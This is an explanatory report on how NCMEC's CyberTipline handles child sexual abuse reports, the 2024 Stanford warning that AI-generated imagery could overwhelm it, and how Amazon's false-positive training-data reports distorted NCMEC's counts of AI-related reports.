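# AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material and the Strain on NCMEC's CyberTipline

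## How does a CyberTipline report get from a platform to the police?

The CyberTipline is the central US system for reporting the sexual exploitation of children online. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by government contracts and grants, created it in 1998 and still runs it. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), a Stanford study based on interviews with 66 people, warned that a coming surge in AI-generated images would multiply the system's existing problems. Whether that has happened depends on what NCMEC counts as an AI-related report and how much work each one creates for the people who receive it.

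Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. The term in US statutes is still "child pornography". AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone has made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it depicts an identifiable child. A report, or tip, is one submission to the CyberTipline. A report may contain many files or none, and hundreds of reports may concern the same offender, so the number of reports is not the number of victims.

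The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of them, and online platforms, which the law calls electronic service providers, sent the rest. The platforms' reports contained 61.8 million files. More than 2,000 platforms have registered to report, but only about 300 submitted reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for over three quarters of the total. A change in one large company's reporting practices can therefore change the national total.

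### Finding a file

Platforms commonly find CSAM by hash matching. A hash is a code that software computes from a file's contents. The platform computes the hash of each uploaded image and compares it with a list of hashes of known CSAM, without anyone having to look at the image. Cryptographic hashes such as MD5 match only identical files. Perceptual hashes, of which Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best known, also match visually similar files, such as a copy that a website compressed on upload, but they occasionally produce false matches. NCMEC keeps one of the main lists. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 platforms.

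A hash list can detect only material that has already been identified. To find new material, platforms rely on user complaints, warnings from trusted outside organisations and their own investigators. Some, mostly larger companies, also use classifiers, which are machine-learning models that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. All of these methods, including hash matching, require staff. Grossman and colleagues heard of one company that turned on PhotoDNA and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its small moderation team for eight months. An employee at another platform admitted that it had been automatically submitting many files that its AI tool had wrongly identified as CSAM.

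### Filling in the form

A platform that reports more than a few times a month usually does so through an API, a direct link between its software and NCMEC's. Others fill in a web form by hand. The contents of reports vary widely because the law does not prescribe them. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a position statement on platform reporting, lists what makes a report useful: the user's name, email address and phone number, the internet (IP) addresses the user connected from, with dates and times, the files themselves, and enough of any chat to show what was going on. Even small omissions can make a report less useful. One platform in the Stanford study at first supplied only the IP addresses users had logged in from, which help police less than the address used for the upload.

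The form also has checkboxes for each file, some of which affect triage, the process of deciding which reports to investigate first. "Potential Meme" marks an image that people share as a joke or in outrage. Such an image can still be illegal, but police seldom need to find the person who shared it quickly, so when the platform ticks the box, NCMEC automatically forwards the report as low priority. Some platforms use the box carefully, and others may not use it at all. Grossman and colleagues found that when a platform reports a meme without ticking the box, an officer spends several minutes closing the report and sometimes gets a search warrant before discovering that the file is a meme.

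The "File Viewed by Company" box records whether a person at the platform has looked at the file. Because of two court rulings, this largely determines whether NCMEC may look at it too. Platforms interpret the box differently, and an unchecked box does not prove that nobody looked. Another box, "Generative AI", lets the platform flag a file it believes is AI-generated.

### A duty to report, but not to search

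Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires US-based platforms to report CSAM once they have actual knowledge of it. A 2024 amendment extended the requirement to online enticement and child sex trafficking. The law does not require platforms to search for any of these. Shehan (2026), testifying to the Senate for NCMEC, pointed out that it also does not require them to remove what they report or to send timely or substantive information.

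Requiring platforms by law to search for abuse material would put prosecutions at risk. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts generally treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable. That rule doesn't apply to a private company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. But if a statute compels the company to search, the company legally becomes an agent of the government, and its searches need warrants. Courts usually exclude evidence found in an unconstitutional search, so defendants could argue that files found under a search mandate should be thrown out.

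Courts have repeatedly rejected defendants' claim that section 2258A turns platforms into government agents. They point to the clause in the statute that disclaims any duty to search, and to the companies' own business interest in keeping such material off their services. Grossman and colleagues judge that the reporting system would effectively collapse if courts stopped seeing the searches as voluntary. NCMEC explains to new platforms by phone what police can and cannot use but does not put that guidance in writing, possibly because of the same legal concern, so a platform can lose the guidance when the employee who took the call leaves.

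### Files that nobody has opened

Unlike the platforms, NCMEC may need a warrant to open a reported file. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is a governmental entity, or at least acts as the government's agent, and that its staff had conducted a warrantless search when they opened a reported email and the four images attached to it. Without a warrant, NCMEC and the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they may not go further than that party did. They can therefore open a file if someone at the platform has already opened it.

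An automated report may reach the police without anyone having viewed the files in it. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported a user's email attachments because they matched images its employees had previously viewed and classified. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened this user's attachments. A San Diego officer then viewed them without a warrant and described them in applications for warrants to search the defendant's home and email account. The court held that the officer had needed a warrant to view the attachments, even though they matched images that Google employees had already seen.

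Two other appeals courts, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, had already ruled the other way on hash matches, but practice has followed the stricter rulings. NCMEC stopped opening files unless the platform indicates that a person has viewed them or that they were publicly available, and many police forces now get a warrant first. The court in *Ackerman* predicted that officers would have no trouble obtaining one. That may be so, but Grossman and colleagues found that even a straightforward application generally delays the search for the most severe cases. Platforms also have an incentive to report automatically, without human review, because it is cheap and spares their moderators from seeing the material. These reports are the hardest for NCMEC and the police to assess.

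### What NCMEC does with a report

NCMEC first tries to work out where the user is, since that determines which police force should receive the report. It found that 77% of the 2025 reports involved users abroad, 9% involved users in the US, and 14% were of unknown origin. So many involve users abroad because American companies have customers around the world and must report regardless of where the user is.

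Analysts also label the files they can view, recording details such as the type of content and the children's estimated ages. They labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Once a file has a label, NCMEC's hash matching recognises it whenever it is submitted again, so staff don't have to view duplicates and have more time for newer imagery. Of the 29.4 million images that platforms submitted in 2025, 48% were unique, as were 28% of the 26.3 million videos. NCMEC also flagged more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

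NCMEC then classifies the report as either a referral or informational. A referral contains enough information for police to act on, typically details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. An informational report either lacks that information or concerns images that are circulating widely and that NCMEC has seen many times, so even a fully documented report of a meme can be informational. NCMEC must make every report available to law enforcement, but it notes that some agencies have chosen not to receive informational reports.

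In 2025 NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports, which together are about two million more than the 21.3 million reports it received. This is probably because NCMEC counts a report that is relevant to several jurisdictions in the total for each. The Office of Justice Programs' *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024) gives the example of an image whose sender and recipient live in different places.

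### Who receives it

Within the US, reports go mainly to the 61 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, regional units that help local police investigate these cases. NCMEC traced about 1.9 million of the 2025 reports to a particular state. It could trace another 153,000 only to the US as a whole, and those go to federal law enforcement. Foreign reports go to police in 170 countries and territories, sometimes through Interpol.

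A task force first reviews the report itself. It may then investigate, hand the report to an affiliated local department, or take no action, and each task force sets its own priorities. Even with a complete report, an officer may need several subpoenas or warrants to connect an account with a person. The central finding of Grossman and colleagues was that reports look much alike until that work is done. Of two reports that each show someone uploading a single file, one may lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader is abusing. Estimates collected for the study put the share of reports to task forces that end in an arrest at 5% to 7.6%.

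Data on what happens to reports is limited because police are not generally required to tell NCMEC the outcome. Task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023 and gave feedback 312,343 times, according to the Office of Justice Programs. Foreign agencies received 33.5 million reports and gave feedback 76,683 times.

### Whether a synthetic image counts as CSAM

Federal law defines child pornography as any of three kinds of image. The first is a visual depiction whose production involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The second is a digital or computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from," an image of a minor engaging in such conduct. The third, which lawyers call a morphed image, is one created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct.

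It is unclear whether the second limb is constitutional. An earlier version, from 1996, banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor, and the Supreme Court struck that wording down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that the government may ban CSAM because making it harms a child, and that an image made without any child does no such direct harm. Congress replaced the wording with "indistinguishable" the following year. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) finds little meaningful difference between the two phrases and notes that no court had ruled on the new one's constitutionality at the time. On Pfefferkorn's reading, the government can ban morphed images, and probably also images from a model whose training data included real abuse imagery, because both harm a real child, but an image with neither feature is protected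 speech unless it is obscene.

The first big test of AI-generated images has come under section 1466A, a separate obscenity statute that applies even if the child does not exist. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the government conceded that the images depicted no actual child. The court ruled in August that the defendant could not be prosecuted for possessing them at home, because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material in the home, with an exception only for CSAM depicting real children. Charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor were not part of the appeal and still stand. The court did not rule on the "indistinguishable" limb. The judges expressed some concern about where the precedents draw the line but considered themselves bound by them. One wrote separately that further guidance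 from the Supreme Court would help, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *7th Circuit* (2026).

Platforms report these images even when they appear to be computer-generated, as Meta did in the CyberTipline report that began the *Anderegg* case. Pfefferkorn had explained why a company would do this. Its moderators often cannot tell a photorealistic synthetic image from a photograph, and they are even less likely to know what a model was trained on. A company that fails to report real CSAM can face criminal liability and heavy fines, but it runs almost no legal risk by reporting an image that turns out to be lawful. NCMEC and the police then have to find out whether the picture shows a real child.

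## Why did Stanford researchers warn in 2024 that AI images could overwhelm the tipline?

Grossman and colleagues published their study on 22 April 2024 through the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services. Only about one of the study's more than 80 pages deals with AI-generated CSAM. Most of the rest describes a system in which police already struggled to tell which reports were urgent, and the warning about AI builds on that problem.

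### The interviews

Between the summer of 2023 and March 2024, the researchers interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, 12 people from civil society groups, eight NCMEC employees, eight people who had worked in US law enforcement and seven federal civil servants. Most of the others were foreign police officers, defence attorneys and prosecutors. In early 2024 the researchers also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, where technical staff explained the data systems and they watched an analyst process reports. If a police officer complained about platforms, the researchers asked a platform for its side, and they spoke to many people two or three times.

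Interviews can show how reports move through the system and where they get stuck, but not how often that happens. Only about a quarter of the people the team approached agreed to talk. The platforms that did were already making some effort to find CSAM, and all but one of the US officers specialised in crimes against children, so the study may understate the difficulties. One officer at a local department called 90% of the reports he received "garbage", even though his task force had already screened them, while an officer in a better-resourced department thought very few of his were useless. Interviews can't establish which experience is typical. Grossman and colleagues recommended that researchers trace a random sample of reports to their outcomes, which they considered the only way to learn what happens to most of them.

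### Why two reports look alike

The study's central finding was that officers often can't tell in advance which report will lead them to a child in danger. Officers said that big cases often came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating. One investigation that began with a single uploaded image ended in five arrests. But one task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year and has to choose which to pursue. Officers look for names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders or local teachers, and otherwise rely on experience.

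The estimate that 5% to 7.6% of reports lead to an arrest rests on little evidence. The lower figure comes from testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2023, and the higher one from one officer's account of that year's reports. A low arrest rate doesn't show how many abusers the police are missing, since many reports concern memes or people who shared an image in outrage. Interviewees believed that full investigation would uncover hands-on abuse in more than 5% of cases, but nobody had measured the rate. One officer estimated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images.

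Grossman and colleagues traced the problem partly to the reporting forms, where most fields are optional and platforms don't always know which ones matter. Police need the time zone of an incident, for example, but many platforms leave that field blank. Most small platforms, unlike large ones, don't get regular feedback from NCMEC. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the study, adds that executives may be unwilling to spend engineers' time on filling in the fields accurately.

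Unmarked memes take up more of the officers' time. NCMEC told one platform that a meme did not meet its definition of CSAM, but the platform disagreed and kept reporting it. The platform did not consistently tick the meme box, and police were still spending substantial time closing those reports when the researchers visited. The law penalises platforms for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

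The court rulings on unopened files made sorting harder still. NCMEC gave the researchers figures on 591,917 reports from 2023 that contained at least one file and that it had considered actionable and sent to task forces. In 40% of them, the platform had not marked any file as viewed or publicly available, so NCMEC could not check the contents and officers would usually want a warrant. None of the interviewees had heard of a judge refusing one, and some task forces applied for warrants in batches covering hundreds of unrelated reports. But getting warrants took time, and platforms had to keep the reported material for only 90 days. By the time a report had passed from NCMEC to a task force and on to a local officer with a warrant, the platform might have deleted the information the officer needed.

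NCMEC could have done more to tell reports apart, but its technical work was slow. It had commissioned a tool to check whether an IP address in a report was also linked to CSAM on file-sharing networks, which would give police a reason to prioritize one of two similar reports. The tool was ready in autumn 2020, but more than three years later NCMEC had still not connected it to its systems. Its analysts searched for suspects' usernames by hand, one social network at a time. NCMEC also had to run its own servers because the law did not protect cloud companies that stored CSAM on its behalf, and this cut it off from much of the machine-learning technology that platforms use. It could not match the technology industry's salaries, and platforms kept hiring its staff.

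### What AI would change

The argument about AI starts from the fact that many reported files are copies, which software can recognise or group so that staff can deal with them together. Shortly before the study came out, NCMEC had its first day with a million reports, compared with an average of about 99,000 a day in 2023. Nearly all of the extra reports concerned one viral meme, and staff wrote code to cluster the images and clear them in bulk. Even so, the backlog took weeks to clear, Alex Stamos, a co-author of the study and former chief security officer at Facebook, said in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024), an Associated Press story.

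A newly generated image matches nothing on any list. If a million different ones arrived in a day, NCMEC could not group them as copies, and a person would have to look at each. Grossman and colleagues judged that this would be "unmanageable with NCMEC's current technology and procedures". Stamos predicted in a podcast episode released with the study, Moderated Content's *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*, that such a day was coming and would end NCMEC's ability to operate.

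NCMEC staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, an average of 40,000 a day. At that rate, a million new images arriving in one day would take 25 days to label. If a million arrived every day, the total would pass the number labelled in all of 2025 in about 15 days. These comparisons are only meant to illustrate the scale. They assume that every image needs a label, that NCMEC is allowed to open every file, and that its staff could not label more than they did in 2025, though they may be able to.

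More AI-generated images would also mean more false leads for the police. An officer who receives one that isn't labeled as synthetic may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, which leaves less time to search for real children.

Software that reliably identified AI-generated images would only partly solve this, because police would still have to investigate some of those images. NCMEC told the researchers about many AI-related reports it had needed to escalate. In some, a person had made images from photographs of a child they had access to. In others, offenders were using generated images for sextortion. Grossman said on Moderated Content that NCMEC had also seen egregious prompts from someone in a position of trust.

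### How strong was the argument?

New AI images could plausibly overwhelm a system that relies on recognizing copies, but Stamos overstated how repetitive the material was. He described a system built on the same few hundred thousand images being shared repeatedly, yet NCMEC counted about 21 million unique images and videos in 2025. Some of these may be altered copies, or files that NCMEC had labelled in earlier years, but the number is so much larger than his that NCMEC must already have been handling much varied material. Once an AI-generated image has been identified, copies of it are also no harder to match than copies of a photograph. The extra work therefore depends much more on how many different images people make and platforms report than on how often people share them.

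For a million unique images to arrive in a day, platforms would also have to find them by means other than hash matching, such as classifiers or checks by AI companies on their own services. An AI company reporting its own users' output would presumably know that the images were synthetic and could label them, which would spare the police at least some of the guesswork.

Past growth in reports was a poor guide to how many AI might add. The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014, 10.2 million in 2017, 21.8 million in 2020 and 36.2 million in 2023. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that the increase over the decade was linear and came largely from growth in the number of social media accounts, which contradicts the common description of an "explosion" of CSAM. Citing the Stanford study, it nonetheless said that the volume was bringing NCMEC close to breaking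 point. If reports rise with the number of users, future growth can be roughly estimated. Generative AI could weaken that link, since one person can produce a very large number of different images. In April 2024 there was little data on whether this was happening, and NCMEC had only begun tracking AI-related reports in 2023.

AI was prominent in the news coverage partly because Stamos had stressed it to reporters. He explained on Moderated Content that people had complained about the CyberTipline for a decade and that it would take a sense of urgency to get anything fixed. Grossman was content with the emphasis because it drew attention to the other findings. The study was more cautious, describing the effects of AI as only beginning to appear and listing whether AI-generated material was overwhelming the tipline as a question for future research.

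### The recommendations

Most of the recommendations would have made sense without AI. Platforms should consistently supply the basic facts about the user, the file, the upload and the time of the incident. They should accurately tick the boxes for memes, viewed files and generative AI. Pfefferkorn later pointed out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that platforms mean different things when they tick the generative AI box. Platforms should also hire more investigators to pursue the worst offenders, and adopt technical standards that record where an image came from, to make AI-generated media easier to recognise.

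Grossman and colleagues' priority for NCMEC was better technology. They wanted it to improve how it links reports about the same offender, so that several police forces don't investigate one person separately, and to start using the file-sharing tool. They also suggested that NCMEC publish hashes of images it had confirmed to be lawful, so that platforms could stop reporting them, and borrow engineers from technology companies for six to twelve months at a time. They wanted Congress to pay for more technical staff without taking the money from the task forces, enable NCMEC to use cloud services, and require platforms to preserve reported material for at least 180 days. In its summary, the Stanford Internet Observatory preferred a full year and also called on the Supreme Court to settle whether police need a warrant to open a file that matches a known hash.

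NCMEC responded that it looked forward to "exploring the recommendations internally and with key stakeholders", according to The Star. In the statement, it agreed that new technology throughout the process would help protect more children, but did not commit to any particular change.

U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, became law on 7 May 2024, within weeks of the study. The study had little to do with the timing, since the Senate had passed the bill on 14 December 2023, four months before the study appeared. The House passed it on 29 April 2024.

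The Act extended the preservation period from 90 days to one year, and it allows platforms to keep the material longer to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. It also shields companies that NCMEC hires to support its CyberTipline work from most civil claims and criminal charges, except in cases of negligence or deliberate misconduct. In return, these companies must limit how many employees can access the material, encrypt it and undergo an independent security audit every year. The Act removed much of the legal obstacle to cloud storage but provided no money for rebuilding NCMEC's systems.

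Other provisions were likely to increase the number of reports. Platforms must now also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which affects any comparison of volumes before and after 2024. Congress also raised the maximum fine for failing to report from $300,000 to $1 million for platforms with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $850,000 for smaller ones. The study had found that platforms report doubtful images partly because they fear fines, so the higher penalties may have led them to send more of these reports, which were already taking up police time.

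The Act allowed NCMEC to issue written guidelines on how to recognise trafficking and enticement, which it did later in 2024. This was a small change from its practice of advising platforms only by phone. The permission did not cover guidance on how to fill in a CSAM report. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, provided some of that guidance in July, when it published free online resources that included a guide to CyberTipline reporting. Its existing help had been for members, who paid at least $10,000 a year.

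Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, reviewed progress 100 days after the study came out and did not claim credit for the changes, most of which had been under way for some time. More funding for NCMEC was still uncertain: a Senate committee had proposed adding $4 million to the federal grant programme for missing and exploited children, bringing it to $107 million, but the House bill kept funding level. Pfefferkorn also listed remaining work. Platforms still needed to invest in the quality of their reports, NCMEC's website still lacked a clear section for companies that wanted to start reporting, and police had yet to work with outside researchers to show how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecution.

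## What do NCMEC's figures on AI-related reports count?

NCMEC counts a CyberTipline report as AI-related if it has a link, or "nexus", to generative AI. The report may contain an AI-generated image, but it may instead concern a user who tried to make one, a sexual conversation with a chatbot, or a photograph of a real child that a company found while gathering data to train a model. NCMEC first put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's scans of training data, and Amazon later found that almost all of its reports were false alarms.

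### The published totals

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to its web page *Generative AI (GAI)*, which it updates from time to time.

The figures for the first half of 2025 were far higher. In July the New York Times published an article that The Star reprinted as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). According to Pfefferkorn, it put the number of AI-related reports from platforms in those six months at 485,000, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. In September, NCMEC's post *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave a lower total for the same months, 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. The post doesn't mention the earlier figure. The two totals are hard to reconcile because Amazon's and OpenAI's reports alone add up to about 455,000. NCMEC may have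 revised its count or left some of those reports out.

In March, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), a first look at the 2025 data, gave a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for the whole year. NCMEC has since changed the number on its web page to "more than 400,000", and Amazon's reports account for the difference.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Companies train AI models on enormous collections of text and images, often copied from the public web, and some CSAM gets copied too. Amazon scans this data before using it. In 2024 it set up a separate account, Amazon AI Services, to report what the scans found. Amazon filed 30,759 reports through the account that year, or about 84 a day, and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025.

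Outsiders first learned what these reports were in January 2026, from a Bloomberg investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Software had compared the training data with hashes of known CSAM, and Amazon had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. With a looser threshold, the software treats weaker resemblances as matches, so it also flags more innocent files.

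Investigators could not act on the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained almost no information about where the material had come from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they did not include the file or its hash either. Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from third parties and did not have these details. It also said that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the channel, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC put more of the responsibility on Amazon in its account to Congress. It said an Amazon representative had described the system as intentionally designed not to keep information about the content or the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child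 Exploitation* (2026).

Amazon then had people review the matches. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, Amazon (2026) said that it had reported 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM from training data in 2025 and that 99.6% were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. If the error rate was the same all year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports from the first half were genuine.

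The public had therefore twice misunderstood the reports, nearly all of which involved neither AI-generated material nor images of real victims. The New York Times first presented them as part of a surge in AI-generated material. It ran a correction the next day, saying that the 485,000 reports also included attempts to generate material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still missed what most of the reports were. After Bloomberg's article, they looked like hundreds of thousands of images of real victims, and Pfefferkorn at first described them that way.

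NCMEC bears some of the blame. It told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026, and Amazon could have told it much sooner. But NCMEC knew that the reports came from Amazon and contained very little information. Its September post still included them in an "alarming" rise without mentioning Amazon, and quoted a senior executive saying that the statistics represented children experiencing "unthinkable harm".

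NCMEC told Congress in an August 2026 update that Amazon staff now check matches from the public web before reporting them, and that the reports now include the file and its web address. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the update in *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

### One checkbox with several meanings

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg's article appeared and argued that the reporting form was partly at fault. Platforms use the "Generative AI" box for files they believe are AI-generated, but also for text prompts asking for CSAM, attempts to upload existing CSAM to an AI service, and real CSAM in training data. A platform can explain what it means in a free-text field, but it may not bother if it files thousands of automated reports. NCMEC had known about the ambiguity for at least a year, because Pfefferkorn and a colleague had discussed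 it with NCMEC staff in February 2025.

The letter asked for a form that lets platforms state what role AI played. Pfefferkorn argued that legislators were using the totals to judge both the problem and NCMEC's need for money, and that the misunderstanding also made Amazon's products look unusually prone to generating CSAM. NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year modernisation of its reporting systems, which would allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that platforms have almost complete control over what they submit, so a better form would help only if they filled it in.

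Amazon's reports would have been useless on any form, but separate boxes for training data and generated images could have prevented the first misunderstanding if Amazon had ticked the right one.

The checkbox alone also can't account for the totals, because platforms marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, far fewer than the number of AI-related reports. Amazon's reports contained no files, so that count may leave out any boxes Amazon ticked. NCMEC may also have classed reports as AI-related because of who sent them or what its staff found in them. Its definition was unclear enough that Senator Ossoff of Georgia asked NCMEC in June 2026 to explain what a "generative AI nexus" was (Ossoff, 2026).

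### The other 400,000

NCMEC has published two versions of its breakdown for 2025. All the figures in the table are rounded, and NCMEC gives most of them as minimums.

| What the reports concerned | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' scans of training data | 1.1 million | not listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
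| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users using AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell how AI was used | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| **Sum without Amazon AI Services** | **330,000** | **397,000** |
| **NCMEC's total** | **1.5 million** | **400,000** |

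The categories in the first version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* added up to only 330,000 reports, although about 400,000 should have remained after excluding Amazon's 1.1 million. The revised version in effect adds the missing reports to the group that NCMEC could not classify, which now makes up about half of the total.

NCMEC's annual report for 2025 also says that more than 182,000 reports "involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of the categories with 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports. The largest category makes up nearly 80% of the total, so what the total measures depends mostly on what that category contains.

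NCMEC has not described that category consistently. Its web page refers to users who "engage or alter" a CSAM file, and the Senate committee's summary says "engage with or alter". The March post says "alter or manipulate", which would mean that every user had tried to change an image. "Engage with" is broader and could cover someone who only uploaded existing CSAM to a chatbot. The report would then concern possession of real abuse material and no attempt to generate anything.

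"Without text prompts included" is also ambiguous. It may mean that users typed no prompts or that platforms left them out of their reports. At least one platform, Elon Musk's xAI, seems to have left them out. It filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and the Senate committee lists the inclusion of image-generation prompts among xAI's later improvements. NCMEC has not said how many of xAI's reports fall into this category. Until it does, the 182,000 is better read as an upper estimate of the known cases in which someone made, had or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. The wording clearly describes such cases for only about 37,000 reports, though the unclassified ones may include many more.

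### How much did the reports increase?

McNulty told Bloomberg in January that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports of 2025 had come in "really, really small volumes" and included details that police could use. NCMEC's later figures contradict both statements. The roughly 400,000 reports not from Amazon were few next to its 1.1 million, and only about 2% of everything the CyberTipline received that year, but they were six times the AI-related total for 2024. NCMEC also told Congress that more than 90% of xAI's reports had originally been unusable because they contained too little information about the user. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, since Bloomberg wrote that other companies had made just "a handful" of those, but even that is hard to reconcile with the 12,000 in the breakdown.

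Pfefferkorn concluded, partly from McNulty's remark, that there "never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM". This was right about Amazon's reports, which accounted for 78% of the New York Times figure. But AI-related reports from all other sources increased greatly. Subtracting Amazon's 380,000 leaves between 60,000 and 105,000 for the first half of 2025, depending on the total used, compared with 6,835 from all sources a year earlier. Roughly 300,000 more must have followed in the second half.

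Removing Amazon from both years makes the growth look steeper. If NCMEC's total for 2024 included the 30,759 reports from Amazon AI Services, other sources sent only about 36,000 that year, and their reports rose elevenfold, rather than sixfold, to 400,000 in 2025. These figures don't show whether AI-generated CSAM itself increased as much, because NCMEC has published no breakdown for 2024 to compare with the one for 2025.

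Some of the growth may come from how companies divide up their reports. OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up 79-fold from 947 a year earlier, according to TechStory. The number of pieces of content in them rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, so the average fell from more than three pieces per report to about one. OpenAI also notes that it may file more than one report about the same user or piece of content, and that its count includes supplements to earlier reports.

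The choice of total matters just as much for long-term comparisons. In November 2026 Childlight, a child safety research institute, published an index that put the increase in AI-related reports since 2023 at more than 8,400%. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) explains that the index compared NCMEC's 4,700 reports for 2023 with the revised figure of more than 400,000 for 2025. With the original 1.5 million, the increase would have been about 31,800%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2023 figure is very low because platforms had no checkbox for AI until October of that year. Childlight cautioned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, and recommended separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children and mixtures of the two.

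### Early figures for 2026

Sen. Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC for annual figures up to the first quarter of 2026, but the numbers made public so far cover only Georgia. NCMEC sent the state's investigators 14 reports involving AI-generated CSAM in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026, according to his office's *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI*. His office called this a 3,100% increase, which understates the change in pace because it compares all of 2023 with a single quarter of 2026.

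These reports are defined more narrowly than the national totals, which makes them more informative about AI-generated CSAM. They roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the national total of AI-related reports rose sixfold. The jump in early 2026 is harder to interpret because NCMEC can send a report to Georgia only if it knows the user is there. NCMEC noted that xAI's reports became more useful in early 2026, and xAI also resubmitted its old reports with locations. Some of the 448 may therefore be reports that NCMEC could not previously trace to a state.

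Reports from AI companies have continued to rise. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, 69% more than in the same months of 2025. By June, xAI had filed over 127,000 reports in 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. The national total for 2026 could still be well below the original 1.5 million, just because Amazon now checks its matches before reporting them.

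### Counting files instead of reports

NCMEC's count of files comes closer to measuring AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 images and videos from CyberTipline reports as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. That is about 14 times as many as the platforms labeled, so the platforms' labels are a poor guide to how much such material they report.

Even if all 158,000 files had arrived in 2025, they would still have made up less than 0.3% of the 55.7 million images and videos that platforms submitted that year, and about 1% of the 14.6 million files that NCMEC's staff labelled. The true share is probably higher, because staff can't open every file and may mistake a realistic synthetic image for a photograph.

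The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose analysts assess the images themselves, found a similar proportion. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, or 1%, were AI-generated. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse that year. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025. If both counts used the same criteria, the number grew by only about 15% between the two years.

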